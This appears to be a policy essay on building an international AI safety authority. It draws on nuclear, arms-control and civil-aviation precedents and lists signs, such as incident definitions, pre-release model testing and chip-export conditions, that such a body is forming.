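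After a near miss, rivals have tended to start by improving communication. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow in June 1963. The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years later, and the two countries first inspected each other's missile bases in 1988, 25 years after the hotline. If the United States and China took as long, starting in 2026, American inspectors would first visit a Chinese AI facility in about 2051.

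Governments have strengthened nuclear controls after learning that a country had cheated or obtained a weapon. India's nuclear test in 1974 led the main suppliers of nuclear technology to agree on common export rules, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to wider inspection rights in 1997. In both cases, the countries that designed the new controls mostly applied them to others.

The response to the Hugging Face incident fits the first pattern. It has produced an emergency channel and many proposals for incident reporting, but no inspectors. A worse accident might lead within months to a binding duty to report incidents. Inspection would probably come only after evidence that a company or government was secretly breaking an agreement, and no such agreement exists yet.

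Once the leading powers want a technical body, they can build one fairly quickly. When more than 50 countries met in Chicago in 1944 to write rules for civil aviation, Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and control fares. The United States, which led in aircraft production, wanted open competition. This dispute was never settled, but the countries agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences, and the aviation organisation was at work by April 1947. Regroup Playbook recommends the same approach for AI, which would put safety standards in a common body and leave disputes over chips and computing power to separate deals.

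That would be the easiest body to create, and it would probably make AI safer, but it would not cover the chips and large data centres through which an authority could control dangerous projects. A skeleton authority is closer to the British proposal of 1944 than to the one that succeeded. The leading country refused the British proposal because it expected to win without it.

The IAEA is a more hopeful precedent. Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957, during the Cold War, with both superpowers as members. They could agree because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and inspections applied mainly to those countries. The United States and China could similarly share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and smaller states. But Chinese companies publish many of the best open models, which Bessent calls dangerous, so the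 two governments would first have to agree on what nobody should release.

### Signs that a skeleton is forming

More summits and longer lists of signatories will say little, because countries can sign a declaration without giving anything up. The following would be better evidence, roughly in the order in which they might come:

- The United States and China publish a definition of a serious AI incident, and one of them uses the channel to report something embarrassing about its own companies.
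- The General Assembly opens negotiations on a single text with a deadline, and at least one of the two takes part. The meeting in May 2027 is the first good opportunity.
- Governments make access to their markets depend on compliance. President Emmanuel Macron of France has already argued for this, in support of a "Paris Call" that 18 leaders and 11 heads of AI organisations have signed (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The Prime Minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants a right to switch off foreign AI systems as a condition of buying them.
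- Foreign or international evaluators test an American and a Chinese model before release, under an agreement that neither company can cancel.
- Countries that make advanced chips sell them only to buyers who accept outside checks on how they use them, and accept the same checks themselves.
- An international body gets its own inspectors, a secure budget and the right to visit sites that governments haven't declared.

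The first two could happen within two or three years without any change in how governments think about sovereignty. The fourth would break with current policy, because each government would have to expose some of its most valuable technology to people it doesn't control. All six together would establish only inspection. The test of a skeleton authority would come when its inspectors found a violation in the United States or China and its council ordered the project to stop. The authority would pass if that government complied although it could have refused.
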